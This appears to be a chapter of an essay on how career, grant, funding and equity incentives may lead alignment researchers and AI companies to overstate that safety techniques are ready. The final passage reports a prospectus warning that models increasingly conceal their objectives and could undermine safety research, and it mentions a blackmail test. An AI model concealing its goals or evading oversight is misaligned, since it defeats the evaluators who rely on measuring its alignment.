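Two large studies bear on whether people exaggerate more early in their careers. In *Meta-assessment of bias in science*, Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis (2017) examined published results using meta-analyses, which pool studies of the same effect and so show which ones reported unusually large effects. They gathered 3,042 meta-analyses from all fields of science and based their main analysis on 1,910 of them, containing 33,355 results. Within each meta-analysis, they checked whether particular features of a study or its authors were associated with larger effects, then combined the findings across meta-analyses.

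Authors who had published for fewer years tended to report larger effects, but the pattern was statistically reliable only for a paper's last author, who in many sciences leads the research group. The finding is therefore mainly about new group leaders and is weak evidence about students.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues surveyed researchers about their own behaviour. They emailed nearly 64,000 addresses, and 6,813 researchers completed the survey. The response rate was about 21% at the institutions where they could calculate it. Respondents used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how often they had engaged in each of 11 questionable practices, such as careless note-taking and leaving out a study's flaws. For at least one practice, 51.3% gave a rating of 5 or more, which the team counted as frequent.

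The odds were 1.16 times as high for doctoral candidates and other junior researchers as for postdocs and assistant professors, after adjustment for other differences. This small gap would raise a rate of 50% to about 54%, and the confidence interval for the ratio, 1.01 to 1.32, only just excludes no difference. The gaps are larger for some of the practices most relevant to readiness claims. Among juniors, 21.2% frequently said too little about the flaws in their studies, compared with 13.7% of associate and full professors, and 20.0% frequently chose references to make their findings look better, compared with 9.5%. Postdocs and assistant professors were the most likely to leave negative studies unpublished, and felt the most pressure to publish and win funding. The survey found no clear difference between ranks in fabrication and falsification.

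Inexperience could explain much of this as easily as ambition could. A student may leave out a limitation because nobody has taught her to see it. Junior researchers may also be franker in surveys, or judge themselves more harshly.

The two studies differ on pressure to publish. In the Dutch survey, people who felt more pressure reported more questionable practices. The odds of reporting them rose by a factor of 1.22 for each standard deviation of pressure, roughly the difference between an average respondent and a fairly stressed one. Fanelli and colleagues found no such link. Authors in countries that pay researchers cash bonuses for publishing, or tie individual careers to it, did not report significantly larger effects than others. The most productive and most cited last authors were less likely to exaggerate.

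The disagreement may come from what each study measured. A country's policy is only a rough measure of how much pressure an individual feels, and a prolific author may publish a lot because she finds it easy. The survey measured felt pressure directly, but it collected all its data at one time, so it cannot show that the pressure came first. A researcher who has cut corners may blame the pressure afterwards. The group with the most to gain from one more paper is hard to identify in either dataset.

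The survey also contains some evidence about q. For each standard deviation increase in researchers' belief that reviewers would detect bad practice, the odds that they had fabricated or falsified anything were 38% lower, but the frequency of questionable practices was no different. One plausible reason is that reviewers can sometimes spot invented data but cannot see studies that an author did not report. A release committee that relies on reading a paper closely would miss those studies too.

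The 51.3% is easy to overinterpret. In *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (2024), Schneider, Allum and colleagues surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries. They concluded that questionable practices were widespread but not systematic, and warned against confusing how many researchers have ever used them with how often they do so.

Neither of the two main studies is specifically about alignment. Fanelli and colleagues needed at least five independent studies of the same question for each meta-analysis, and alignment has few questions that five teams have measured in comparable ways. The Dutch survey covered people at universities and university medical centres, but many of the alignment claims that affect releases come from companies. Fanelli and colleagues did check whether studies with a company author reported larger effects. Their main analysis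 found no difference, but a variant found one.

The career-stage effect may well run in the same direction in alignment, where deadlines and inexperience also exist, but there is no basis for estimating its size there. It also wouldn't help much in judging a single announcement, because an odds ratio of 1.16 is too small to justify distrusting a particular student. Fanelli and colleagues found that study size is a much better warning sign. Small studies tended to report larger effects, and this pattern accounted for about 27% of the variation in results, while no other bias for which they gave a figure accounted for more than 1.2%. Anyone judging an announcement will therefore learn more from the number of trials than from the author's career stage.

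### Who is most certain

The announcement model depends on what the announcer believes, and the announcer may not have built the technique. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) graphs the pattern that Brown and Michael borrowed, in which users trust a technology more than its builders do. MacKenzie's best-known case is the accuracy of nuclear missiles. According to the blog post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), the greatest doubts about missile accuracy came from people with a stake in the alternative, such as Barry Goldwater, a 1964 presidential candidate who favoured bomber aircraft.

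In the first numerical example, a builder who gives her technique an even chance should announce only if q is below 0.6. Her manager, who has seen the summary but not the failed runs, might put the chance at 80%, which raises the limit to 0.9. If q is between 0.6 and 0.9, the manager would announce and the builder would wait. Handing the decision to a manager can therefore lead to early announcements even when the rewards are the same and nobody is dishonest.

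The trough is useful as a warning, but it is not a reliable rule. The 2007 post objects that the graph has only one axis, distance from the work, when Goldwater's doubts had at least as much to do with politics. Lahsen raised a more serious problem in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), a study of climate modelling based on interviews and observation of modellers at work. Several groups build each model and many of the builders also use it, so it is hard to separate builders from users. She also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see the flaws in their own models.

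Alignment looks more like climate modelling than missile guidance because the same people can be both builders and users. Leike's team at Anthropic, for example, trains Claude and relies on it to write code. A senior scientist who is convinced of her approach resembles Lahsen's modellers, and working closely on a technique doesn't guarantee that she will doubt it. Anyone judging whether a technique is ready should consult both the person who ran the tests and an experienced user who has seen it fail and had no part in designing it.

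### Rewards for breaking a method

Researchers can also build a career on showing that other people's methods fail. If enough of them try, false claims do not last long, q rises, and announcing early no longer helps a researcher's career. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that AI security, a neighbouring field concerned with deliberate attacks on AI systems, already rewards such work too much. Zhang counted 644 papers whose main contribution was an attack and 518 that offered a defence among the references in 16 review papers.

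Zhang gives several reasons why attacks are easier to publish than defences. An attack has to succeed only once, on one version of one model, perhaps under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system less useful. Every new model also gives researchers a new target to attack, whereas a defence that works today may look like a temporary fix.

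The ratio of attack papers to defence papers varies by where the work appeared. At security conferences and journals there were 2.1 attack papers for each defence, and at the computer vision conference ECCV there were 17. But at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, defences slightly outnumbered attacks. An alignment researcher who submits to those conferences cannot assume that many rivals will try to break her method. The figures also cover papers that reviewers of the field chose to cite, sorted by hand, and do not show who got jobs or grants.

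More attackers would not necessarily raise q for a given technique either, because they may prefer an easy or famous target, and they need access to the model. The rewards can also bias attackers' claims. Zhang complains that attack papers often make threats look more severe than they are in practice, so an announcement that a technique is broken needs the same checks as one that it works.

### Rewards for alarm

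Some people suspect that AI companies gain by frightening the public. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, October 2026), published after company leaders had begun calling for slower progress, describes three versions of this charge. According to these, warnings of extinction advertise how powerful the product is, distract attention from present harms such as plagiarism, or persuade governments to restrict AI to a few large, well-connected companies. Alexander considers all three clearly false.

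His first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over the future. Several people have also given up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

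Alexander's second argument is that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, can hardly have invented his worry about superintelligence to sell a product that did not exist. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already talking publicly about getting AI developers to cooperate on safety. Alexander adds that these statements would have been very stupid corporate plots.

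This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are a marketing invention, but weaker evidence that incentives have no effect on them. A person can sincerely hold a belief for years and still choose when and how strongly to repeat it partly for business reasons. Academics who say their subject could end the world may benefit from the attention too, and Garriga-Alonso has made a similar point about safety researchers. Alexander also counts Geoffrey Hinton among the experts without company ties, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

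A company can gain both by saying that advanced AI is extremely dangerous and by saying that its own techniques make its models safe enough to buy. These incentives can reinforce each other, because customers who take the danger more seriously may pay more for models they believe are safe.

Alexander's argument from timing suggests a way to check a readiness claim. Someone judging the claim can look up what the researcher wrote about the technique before she had anything to gain from it. If she was equally confident as a student with no connection to the company, her present salary does not explain her confidence, though she may have been wrong all along.

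### How far an interest counts against a claim

Motive alone cannot settle whether a claim is true, because people on every side have motives. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not worried about extinction. His company gives him a reason to be calm, but that does not show he is wrong. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that a finding is less likely to be true where financial and other interests are greater, and he listed other factors that also lower the odds, such as small studies and flexible methods of analysis.

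The announcement model can be illustrated with 100 techniques, each with an even chance of working. Half belong to authors who test first and announce only what passes, so they make 25 announcements, all true. The other half belong to authors who announce at once, and 25 of their 50 announcements are true. A judge who cannot tell the two groups apart should expect two-thirds of the 75 announcements to be true. If she learns that a particular author had a deadline and skipped the test, her estimate for that technique should fall to one-half, the same as before the announcement. She should then ignore the announcement, but the deadline is not evidence that the technique fails, and she should still judge any published results on their merits.

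## Grants and funding cycles

When a deadline tempts a researcher to announce early, it is often one set by her funder. As of late 2026, AI companies, philanthropists and governments all fund alignment research, and they decide at different times whether to continue.

### Who pays, and when they decide

Inside a company, an alignment team competes with product teams for staff and for compute, the chip time needed to train and test models. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and that researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity for new projects between budget meetings. A team with a four-year research plan would go through about sixteen of these quarterly rounds. In each round, it may have only an unfinished experiment to show when competing with product teams that can point to their customers.

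The biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety non-profits is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched the organisation now called Coefficient Giving in 2011. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, in November 2025. When a swarm of AI agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other group to analyse the breach. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, says such expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

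*2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion in 2025, an increase of over 50%, and is on course for $2 billion in 2026. Those totals include global health and farm animal welfare, so they are a poor guide to what alignment researchers receive.

Governments also fund some of the work, through bodies such as the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Dalrymple's employer, and the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and several other countries. Berger, who heads a philanthropic organisation, says the institutes have struggled to keep their staff. He thinks philanthropy should pay for technical expertise until governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could then hire the people it has supported. This view suits his organisation's interests, but it may well be right.

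A researcher applying for a grant has to promise results because she has none yet. At renewal, she has to show that the first grant produced some. In a company's budget round, her team has to look more useful than the other teams competing for the same chips, and when she applies for a job, she needs finished work to show. In the announcement model, a result is worth less if it misses any of these dates.

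### What applicants write

Medicine has the best records of how grant applicants describe their work. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined 901,717 summaries of projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1985 and 2020. They identified adjectives whose frequency had changed, and two of the three researchers read samples of each adjective in context. They classed an adjective as hype if more than 30% of its uses were promotional. A use counted as promotional if deleting the word or replacing it with a neutral one would not change the information in the sentence.

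"Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Successful National Institutes ..." lists 139 promotional adjectives, 130 of which became more common over that period. In 1985, 72% of the abstracts contained at least one, and in 2020, 97% did. Adjectives as a whole did not become more frequent, so applicants were choosing different ones. "Novel" increased the most. The list also includes "ready", "deployable" and "scalable", and "scalable" did not appear in the 1985 abstracts.

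Published papers changed in a similar way. *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts* (Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte, 2015) tracked 25 positive words, such as "robust" and "unprecedented", in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The share of records with at least one of these words in the title or abstract rose from 2.0% in 1974–80 to 17.5% in 2014. Neutral words showed no such rise, and use of the positive words in books grew by only 46% between 1975 and 2009.

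Some of the wording in research papers may come from grant applications. In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023) searched 2,394,480 abstracts of papers from NIH-funded projects for 139 promotional adjectives and found that 133 had become more common, mostly in step with their use in grant applications. One likely reason is that researchers reuse sentences they spent weeks polishing for an application. An alignment team could likewise announce a result in words it first wrote to win a grant.

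Competition for money is a plausible cause of all this, but none of these studies measured it. The funder's own wording is another possible cause. In a second study from 2022, *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell searched 16,495 of the NIH's calls for applications and found all but one of the adjectives. Their combined frequency rose by 41% between 1992 and 2020. The NIH also tells applicants that reviewers will score "innovation" and "significance", so an applicant who calls her project innovative may only be responding to those criteria.

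The NIH archive contains only successful applications, so it cannot show whether promotional wording helps win funding. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses the full text of more than 11,000 applications, both funded and rejected. Most went to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and the rest went to the NIH from one American university. Promotional words made up 1.02% of the text in applications that the foundation funded and 0.98% in those it rejected, a difference of two words in a 5,000-word proposal.

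The gap looks larger between the applications with the fewest promotional words and those with the most. After adjustment for the applicant's record and other differences, their estimated chances of funding from the foundation were 14% and 22%. The youngest applicants used nearly 50% more of these words than the oldest, and applicants asking for the largest sums used more than those asking for the smallest. This fits the idea that applicants use more promotional language when they have more to gain, but the study cannot show that the words improved anyone's chance of funding.

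### Why promotional wording does not make a claim false

These studies define hype as words that a reader can delete without losing information, so deleting them leaves the factual claim unchanged. For example, "a novel method cut deception by half" and "a method cut deception by half" are either both true or both false, unless the novelty is in dispute.

The applicants who used more promotional language may also have had stronger ideas. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) scored applications to the Danish foundation on how unusual their combinations of cited work were. Applications with more promotional words tended to score higher, and the resulting papers tended to appear in more frequently cited journals. Journal placement is limited evidence of merit, because journal editors may like confident prose as much as grant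 reviewers do. An unusual combination of references also doesn't guarantee that an idea works. Oddly, the novelty score had no clear relationship with funding, although the promotional words did.

Vinkers and colleagues suspect exaggeration but concede that science may simply have improved over four decades. They counted words without reading the sentences around them, so they would have counted the "robust" in "no robust effect" as positive.

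A judge can delete the promotional adjectives from an announcement and see what claim is left. Words like "ready", "deployable" and "scalable" need more care, because they may be merely promotional in a grant application but can be the whole claim in an announcement about an alignment technique. When they are the whole claim, the judge should ask for the evidence behind them.

### The Superalignment promise

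On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were to lead it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving "the core technical challenges" within four years and said that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike calling this the largest investment in alignment ever made.

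The team lasted less than eleven months. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later, on 17 May. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the work into its broader research.

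About half a dozen people familiar with the team, speaking anonymously, told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised compute and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for flex capacity. One said that nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the rest in the fourth year. Most said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, but one said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

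A later *New Yorker* investigation, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, put the team's actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. The pledge referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so that figure alone doesn't prove the company broke its promise. If its total compute had since grown tenfold, 20% of the old amount would be 2% of the new one. But Kahn's sources compared the team's share with the July 2023 amount and still said it was far less than promised. According to the magazine, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him that the commitment had never been realistic. Researchers also believed that OpenAI was keeping its best chips for work that made money, which the company disputes.

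Whether the four-year goal was a promissory claim or an honest target depends partly on how testable the Superalignment team made it, and the team did more than most. It admitted that it had no solution and was "not guaranteed to succeed", and it said in a footnote that solving the problem would include convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that it was solved. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan), Leike said that after two years the team should know which techniques could align a human-level automated researcher, that after three it should have mostly built one, and that the last year was for using it. He also said the team would have to tell the public if it missed the goal, because "we are accountable to that goal".

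He also named two things that would change the schedule. Slow progress in AI might leave the team without a model good enough to do the research, but the problem would then be less urgent. Faster progress could leave the team with less than four years. These conditions are sensible, though the first also gives the team an acceptable reason for finishing late.

The announcement also served to recruit staff. It described the problem as tractable and ended with an appeal to machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to "make the switch". Leike later told the *New Yorker*: "It was a pretty effective retention tool." The goal worked as a promise that helped attract and keep people, and it was probably also sincere. Leike was still pursuing the same plan at Anthropic in January 2026, when he wrote that a human-level automated alignment researcher was "in sight". His 2023 schedule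 would have had one mostly finished about six months later.

The compute pledge deserves a harsher judgement because a company can decide how many of its own chips a team gets, while nobody can guarantee a scientific breakthrough. OpenAI did not define the share for each year, which made the pledge hard to enforce while researchers were basing career decisions on it. If the report of Murati's remark is accurate, at least one senior executive came to believe the company could never have kept the promise.

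The team's end is therefore weak evidence about whether alignment researchers promise too much. The team did not get the resources it had based its target on, and the target date, mid-2027, has not arrived. OpenAI also kept working on alignment. An employee who posts as roon wrote in 2026 that its alignment team was among the company's largest and best-supplied research programmes, and did much the same kind of work as the old one. thezvi accepts that the work is real but doubts that it could ever align a superintelligence.

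After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasized testing models under development and a tight feedback loop between safety and capabilities. In a quarterly budget round, a team that can improve the next model has an advantage over one working on a problem that does not exist yet. Favoring the first team may be a reasonable way to spend money, but it also gives researchers a reason to describe long-term work as useful now.

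### Safety charities and AI share prices

In September 2026 Berger told Smith that American philanthropy might soon gain about $40 billion a year, which Berger compared to four or five Gates Foundations. The estimate comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She calculated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spent 10% of that each year, they would give away $37 billion.

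The money would go to every kind of cause. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would reach Coefficient, because the prospective donors at Anthropic will each decide for themselves. Stan (2026) correctly calls the figure a projection in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, but the article's summary line describes it as Coefficient's "next $40bn a year".

Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of AI company valuations, like a financial contract whose value depends on another asset. If charities that test AI models depend on gifts of AI shares, a finding that frightens investors could shrink the budget for the next test. So far, the dependence is weaker than this comparison suggests. Most of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune began with Facebook. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a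 research centre on philanthropy, that other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025, which is at most a fifth of that year's total. But Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, so the share from AI wealth may grow. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation".

Moskovitz has a more direct connection, as one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a former non-voting observer on its board. According to a *New York Times* report excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. The transfer removes most of their personal motive to protect the share price, but the non-profit still has more to spend if the price rises. Their spokesman would not name the non-profit, so outsiders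 cannot tell whether it pays any alignment researchers.

When Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that the company should slow down. A simple theory of financial interest would predict the opposite, since their stake would be worth billions of dollars.

The listing met one of the two conditions in Ransohoff's model, but the $40 billion a year is still a projection. The more than $80 billion that Anthropic raised goes to the company, and charities gain only when shareholders choose to give. Over time, a listing could make safety charities less dependent on AI valuations, because foundations can sell listed shares and buy other assets, while shares in a private company may be hard to sell. A check of a charity's independence, which also matters in choosing a reviewer, therefore needs to cover how much AI stock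 its funders still hold as well as where their money came from.

### Funders who pay for an unsolved problem

A funder who pays people to work on an unsolved problem has no reason to keep paying once they solve it. One would therefore expect grant-funded researchers to exaggerate how much work remains, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso has suggested safety researchers do.

The grant-language studies offer some support. Millar and colleagues' list of hype adjectives has a category for words that dramatise problems, such as "alarming", "dire" and "unmet". In papers from NIH-funded research, "unmet" became more than a hundred times as frequent between 1985 and 2020, though it is still rare. Vinkers and colleagues found that the share of records with negative words rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. But the share with positive words rose much more, and a word like "ineffective" may describe an older treatment that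 the researchers hope to replace.

Funders can also become attached to a problem. Coefficient took up AI risk about ten years ago, when many people found it weird, and Berger now says its early bets "look quite prescient". A grantee who showed that the danger was small would help the world but make those bets look worse. Coefficient may still welcome such a result, and its published grant records don't show that it has punished a grantee for one.

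The best pitch to a funder is probably that the problem is grave and unsolved but that the applicant is making progress. OpenAI made this argument in 2023 when it called superintelligence alignment both unsolved and tractable, and Leike made it again in the title and subtitle of his 2026 essay. Both statements may be accurate, but they are also what a researcher would write if she wanted her programme to continue.

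Philanthropic funding may encourage researchers to claim progress on a technique but discourage them from claiming it is finished. A company with a model to release has more reason to say the technique is finished. To look for this difference, a reviewer can ask a claimant for her latest grant renewal or internal budget request and compare it with the public announcement. If she told her funder that the method still fails in important cases but told customers that it was ready, she should explain what changed between the two statements.

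## Startup sales, share listings and employee equity

Unlike a grant, which pays for more work, shares can make a researcher rich. Many AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or the right to acquire them. Founders, staff and investors can turn their shares into money at an exit, when the company is sold or listed on a stock market.

### When shares reward a claim of maturity

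New employees seldom own their shares outright. The shares vest, meaning that employees earn them by staying, often in instalments over several years, and lose the rest if they leave early. Vesting therefore rewards employees for staying, regardless of what they announce. An employee who expects a large block of shares next month has a reason not to quarrel with her manager, so vesting is more likely to keep doubters quiet than to make anyone exaggerate.

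In an acquisition, a claim that a technique is mature matters most while the two sides negotiate the price. The buyer can send engineers to examine the technique before agreeing to a price, and the contract can make exaggeration less profitable. *Reactive Outsourcing of Technological Innovations* (Hermosilla, 2018) explains that companies that license a startup's drug typically make most of the payment depend on later milestones and sales. The buyer of an alignment technique could likewise hold back part of the price until an outside team has tested it.

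A listing sells shares to the public, and the price then depends on what investors believe about the company. Insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after the listing in which they may not sell. *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, model prospectus wording from the law firm Cooley, applies both vesting and lock-up limits to shares from employee plans. A lock-up gives the public time to learn about the company before insiders sell, but it also means insiders would like the price to be high on the date it ends.

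Owning shares changes the earlier model of the decision to announce. An error exposed before a shareholder sells can cost her money. If it is exposed after she sells, it can still damage her reputation, but she keeps the proceeds.

How much someone gains from overstating a result depends on what else their company has to sell. Suppose a founder owns 20% of a startup whose only product is one alignment technique, and a buyer would pay $50 million if convinced that the technique works and $5 million otherwise. Convincing the buyer is worth $9 million to the founder. An employee with $900,000 of shares in a very large AI company gains $9,000 if her announcement raises the share price by 1%, and few announcements about a single technique would raise it that much. On this reasoning, the financial temptation to overstate one result is greatest in small companies with nothing else to sell.

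### Companies with one drug to test

The closest quantitative evidence comes from medicine. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, all from companies that were already publicly traded. A new drug goes through three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests safety, usually on fewer than 30 patients. Phase II tests whether the drug works, on up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III may involve thousands. After each phase, the company decides whether to pay for the next.

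Guedj and Scharfstein compared mature companies with young ones, which they defined as those with annual revenues of $30 million or less. The young companies had no drug on the market and often only one in trials. Guedj and Scharfstein also split the young companies into those with more than $30 million in cash and those with less.

| Company | Phase I drugs that entered Phase II within two years | Of those, drugs that entered Phase III within three years |
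|---|---|---|
| Mature | 63 of 139 (45%) | 22 of 63 (35%) |
| Young, all | 59 of 96 (61%) | 8 of 59 (14%) |
| Young, more cash | 31 of 41 (76%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |
| Young, less cash | 28 of 55 (51%) | 7 of 28 (25%) |

The young companies' drugs also did worse in Phase II. On average, tumours shrank in 6% of their patients, compared with 12% for mature companies. Among drugs that had moved to Phase II within two years, the gap was 4.4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. After Guedj and Scharfstein adjusted for cancer type, cancer stage and earlier treatment, the gap grew to 5.9 points and became statistically significant. Regulators eventually approved 6% of the young companies' drugs and 15% of the mature companies'. Among drugs that had entered Phase II quickly, the figures were 8.5% and 28.6%.

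Guedj and Scharfstein explain the pattern as an agency problem, in which managers' interests differ from those of the shareholders they act for. Suppose a Phase II trial costs $25 million, success would be worth $200 million, and the company could sell the untested drug for $5 million. The trial is worth running for shareholders if the chance of success is at least 15%, because 15% of $200 million covers the $25 million cost and the $5 million lost sale. But if the drug is the company's only one, a manager who drops it may lose her job and find her specialised knowledge useless. If continuing the project is worth $10 million to her, she will go ahead at any chance of success above 10%. A senior manager at a large company can drop one drug and promote another, so she doesn't have this reason to favour a weak candidate.

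Cash matters because a company without it has to persuade somebody else to pay. In the same invented example, an investor who had to cover the whole $25 million would refuse if the chance of success were below 12.5%. A manager whose company already has the money doesn't need anyone's agreement. This would explain why the young companies with more cash moved the most drugs into Phase II and why so few of those drugs succeeded afterwards.

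Guedj and Scharfstein say that the private benefit in this explanation can equally stand for a manager's excessive optimism about her drug. Their data therefore cannot distinguish a manager who is protecting her job from one who sincerely believes in a weak drug.

Guedj and Scharfstein also tested whether young companies were taking sensible gambles on drugs with bigger potential rewards. When they adjusted for the size of the market and the novelty of the drug, the gap in moving to Phase II barely changed. The young companies' drugs that reached the market averaged $13 million in first-year sales, compared with $100 million for the mature companies' drugs, although the young companies' average is based on only seven products.

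Inexperience is harder to rule out as an explanation. Other economists had earlier found that small companies succeed less often in Phase II, which they attributed to large companies having learned how to run trials. An inexperienced company may also mistake weak Phase I results for promising ones. But inexperience does not readily explain why young companies with more cash would do worse than those with less. The cash result is firmer for the move into Phase II than for the move into Phase III. When Guedj and Scharfstein used a method that accounts for how long each drug had been in testing, both groups of young companies were less than half as likely as mature ones to reach Phase III at any given time, and the two groups differed little.

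The approval figures may also have changed since the study ended, because many drugs were still in testing. At that point, 42% of the young companies' candidates were in Phase II, compared with 19% of the mature companies'. The young companies had abandoned or stopped reporting work on 25% of their candidates, compared with 43% for the mature companies, which is perhaps the most direct sign that young companies were reluctant to give up. Nearly two-thirds of the young companies' drugs had some kind of alliance behind them, typically with a large pharmaceutical company, but these drugs moved into Phase II at about the same rate as the others.

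This evidence covers decisions to run trials, and no one checked what the companies told the public. The companies had already listed, so their managers were not preparing an exit. Guedj and Scharfstein left out 65 drug candidates from private companies, where that motive would have been stronger. They suggest that venture capitalists, who invest in young private companies, might push a weak drug into a later phase to make a listing easier, but they did not test this.

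The study still gives anyone judging a readiness claim a reason to ask what the claimant would do next if the technique failed. A startup built around a single method may have to close, while a team with four other methods in development can drop one. Cancer patients also had a protection that alignment lacks, because a weak drug that entered Phase II too early still faced a larger trial and a regulator before anyone could sell it. A developer can put an alignment technique into a product after only its own tests.

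### Buyers in a hurry

Buyers have incentives too. Hermosilla (2021), in *Rushed Innovation*, found that large pharmaceutical companies became more likely to license a drug from another company in the year after one of their own drugs failed in Phase III, a late and very expensive stage of testing. That is fast, because a careful buyer may screen 80 to 100 companies to find one or two candidates and then spend another year on checks and negotiation. Drugs licensed in this rush were significantly less likely to reach the market than drugs licensed under normal conditions. ACRP's *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development* (2020), a summary of the research for people who run clinical trials, gives the difference as about 10%.

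Hermosilla's 2018 paper, apparently an earlier version of the study, covers twenty of the largest companies from 2001 to 2015. Among companies that reacted to a failure, the chance of licensing a drug in the following year rose by about 8 percentage points, an increase of nearly half over the usual rate. Larger companies reacted more often. The companies most likely to react were also the most likely to see the licensed drug fail.

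Hermosilla suspects that the problem arises in the last steps of the deal, when a hurried buyer may accept a poorly drafted contract or skip checks. Another possible cause, described in an article in Pharmaceutical Executive (2020), is that companies tend to reward heads of research partly for activity, such as the number of drugs in development, because successful drugs are so rare. A manager with a gap to fill may then gain from buying something quickly even if it later fails. This doesn't show that the sellers exaggerated, but it does show that a large, expert company can pay for a technology without having checked it well. A purchase is therefore weak evidence that the technology works.

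Large technology companies have bought several AI security startups since 2024. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which tested models for weaknesses and sold a filter to block harmful inputs and outputs. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, whose tools included scanners for malicious code hidden in AI models, and Check Point bought Lakera, which screened the text sent to a model for attacks. These products protect AI systems from outsiders, so they are related to alignment techniques but not examples of them. Their makers still faced the incentives described here.

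For all three startups, there appears to be no published comparison of the company's claims before the sale with the product's results in independent tests. The claims may have been entirely accurate. A fair comparison would test the exact version on sale at the time against attacks its makers had not seen. It would count false alarms as well as missed attacks, because a filter that blocks everything would miss no attacks. Such a comparison becomes harder after a sale, when the buyer merges the product into its own. The buyer may have run such tests before paying, but it has little reason to publish a bad result about a product it now sells.

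### The Anthropic listing

At Anthropic, a large part of the staff's pay depends on a share price that now changes daily. The company listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes when insiders can sell. On the first trading day, current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Further lock-ups end on 15 December, 5 and 19 January, and 2 February. By then, insiders will have been able to sell about 1.6 billion shares. Another 1.7 billion can be sold after the annual results, and the rest in batches over the next year.

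A lock-up ends every few weeks, so almost any announcement Anthropic makes about alignment will fall near one of these dates, and the overlap is little evidence of deliberate timing. The staggered schedule also reduces what insiders could gain from a single well-timed exaggeration, because most of them will still hold shares when outsiders have had time to test the claim.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, contains unusually strong warnings. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people within the company share this concern. It also says that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, which models increasingly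 carry out. It adds that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". That last warning applies to every readiness claim the company makes, including a reported score of zero on a blackmail test.

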